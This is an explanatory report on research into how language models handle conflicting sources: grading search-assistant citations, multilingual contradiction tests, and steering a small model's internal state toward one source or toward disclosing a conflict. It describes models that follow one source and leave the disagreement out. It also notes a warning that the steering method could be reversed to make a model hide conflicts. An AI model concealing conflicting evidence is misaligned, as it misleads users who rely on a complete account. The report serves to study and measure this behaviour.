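One of the spoiled answers in the study concerned whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The correct option was that only importing and selling gum are illegal. Several documents stated that chewing it was illegal too, and the model switched to the wrong answer after reconsidering the conflict.

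### Judging sources as well as conflicts

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, developed a test that addresses part of the weighting problem. An AI judge works through a list of checks and stops at the first failure. The answer must cite a relevant source for its main claim, support it with at least two sources, and draw on independent evidence. It must then acknowledge any conflict between the sources, attribute each position to its source, and weigh the sources' authority, dates and internal consistency.

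The test covered 256 answers from Tencent Yuanbao, a Chinese search assistant, all of which had already passed a check of whether the final answer was right. In 85 cases, the cited sources were not independent, for instance because several pages traced back to the same report. Another 32 answers (12.5%) left out a conflict that was in the search results. The true number could be higher, because 112 answers failed an earlier check and were not checked for conflicts.

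Zhao and colleagues then trained a small model to apply the test and used its scores as a reward for training Qwen3-8B. They kept Qwen's search results the same, so training could change only its written answers. On 512 questions, Qwen's average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19 out of 7, as judged by a different model.

Most of that improvement came from better citation. The number of answers that failed either of the first two checks, for having no relevant citation or too few supporting sources, fell from 228 to 24. Among the answers that reached the conflict check, 63 of 161 (39%) missed a conflict before training, and 110 of 316 (35%) did afterwards. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different answers, but a developer who saw only the average could easily think the model had become much better at reporting conflicts.

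### One name when the articles give two

The simplest test of disclosure uses two statements that can't both be true. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) inserted such statements into collections of real news articles in five languages. One article might name John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of Cinderfax, an invented band, while another named John Ashwren. They asked 12 models who the original vocalist was. With collections of about 1,000 words, no model gave both names in more than 1% of 2,400 attempts, and GPT-5.2 never did.

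The prompt, however, ended with "Answer with only the full name", which left little room to mention a disagreement. When Östling and Kurfalı removed that sentence, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 attempts (37%) on a short text, and only one name in the rest. The smaller GPT-5 nano gave both in 12% of attempts, and in only 0.4% (12 of 3,000) when the collection grew to 25,000 words. The models were on their lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have helped. A health app that allows only one-line answers would probably mention disagreements less often than GPT-5.2 did here.

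The language of an article also affected which name the models chose. They tended to favour the language of the question and pass over statements in Russian. When the 25,000-word collections contained English and Russian articles, GPT-5.2 picked the name in the English article both before and after the researchers swapped the two articles' languages in 80 of 120 comparisons. It picked the name in the Russian article both times in 6.

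Language affected choices much more than Östling and Kurfalı suggest. They write that other factors decided at least 90% of choices, but they divided each language pair's results by 1,200, which is the total number of comparisons for all ten pairs. Language might also lead a summary to leave out a Russian trial that contradicts an English one, though nobody seems to have tested this with medical studies.

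### Reading which source a model is following

These tests examine the finished answer. Assefa and Cho also measured what happened inside a model as it generated an answer. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and repeated part of the work on Gemma 3 1B. Each question came with two documents that gave incompatible answers, such as 1922 and 1985 for the year Ireland gained independence.

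A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Assefa and Cho recorded the lists from the middle of Qwen while it wrote its answers. They calculated one average for answers that came from Document 1 and another for answers from Document 2. The difference between the averages gives a direction, and a new answer's position along it indicates which document the answer is following.

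Real lists have many numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose the average is (2, 1) for Document 1 and (6, 4) for Document 2. The difference is (4, 3), which has a length of √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the direction is (4/5, 3/5) or (0.8, 0.6). An answer's position is then

position = 0.8 × first number + 0.6 × second number

The two averages are at 2.2 and 7.2, so the midpoint is 4.7. A new answer with the numbers (5, 3) is at 5.8, so it is on Document 2's side.

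On new questions, given one answer drawn from each document, this readout would put the two in the right order about 99% of the time. It followed the document the model had used even when the researchers swapped the order of the documents. But it works best while the model is writing the answer, when a person could see which year the model gave. This result alone could therefore be a by-product of the text.

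Assefa and Cho therefore changed the internal state to see whether the answer changed too. Without intervention, 51.5% of Qwen's answers came from Document 2. Pushing the internal state towards Document 2 raised the share to 74.7%, and pushing it the other way lowered the share to 32.2%. A push in a random direction made almost no difference. The internal state therefore helps determine which source the answer uses. The effect was much weaker in Gemma, where a push switched the source in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 of 960 for a random push.

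### Getting the model to mention the conflict

Assefa and Cho next told Qwen to mention any conflict between the documents, and it did so in 529 of 1,500 answers (35.3%). The true rate may be slightly higher, because 181 of the answers were cut off before the end. In a separate audit of what the model disclosed without being asked, the rate was 10.9%. Asking therefore seems to help with simple conflicts between two documents, but Qwen still left the conflict out most of the time.

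Even the answers that mentioned the conflict weren't always neutral. In 193 of the 529, Qwen noted the disagreement but still favoured one document.

The researchers found a second direction that separated answers that disclosed a conflict from those that didn't. It appeared in a later layer, just before the answer began, and was less reliable than the readout for the source. This suggests that choosing a source and disclosing a conflict are at least partly separate processes. A model can process both documents, follow one and answer without mentioning the other.

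The next test used 109 questions on which Qwen had given a one-sided answer despite the instruction, and which it couldn't answer correctly without the documents. Pushing Qwen's internal state towards disclosure corrected up to 29 of these failures. Adding a second push, away from settling on one side, corrected 46 (42%), while 56 answers remained one-sided. In one example, Qwen first answered that the first Pokémon game came out in 1989. After the push towards disclosure, it gave both 1989 and 1996 and said the documents couldn't settle the question.

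The 46 came from the best of several settings, so the method might recover fewer failures on new questions. A developer would also need to check that it doesn't make a model report conflicts between documents that agree.

A model with about one billion parameters is far smaller than those behind the main health tools, and larger models may handle conflicting sources differently. The questions were also not medical, and most had short factual answers, while a dispute about graded exercise involves different patients, outcomes and standards of evidence. In the Pokémon example, disclosing the conflict also created false balance, because the first game did come out in 1996.

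If the readout works in larger models, a company could use it to flag answers that rely on one side of a conflict without mentioning the other. The readout requires access to the model's internal numbers, which outside auditors of commercial tools rarely have, while ConflictScore needs only the answer and the documents. Assefa and Cho warn that someone could reverse the readout method to make a model hide conflicts.

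*When Evidence Conflicts* proposes a remedy that doesn't require access to the model's internals. A tool would first rewrite the conflicting documents as a short account of their disagreement, then answer from that account. The proposal still needs testing, and it would work only if the rewriting step kept every side.
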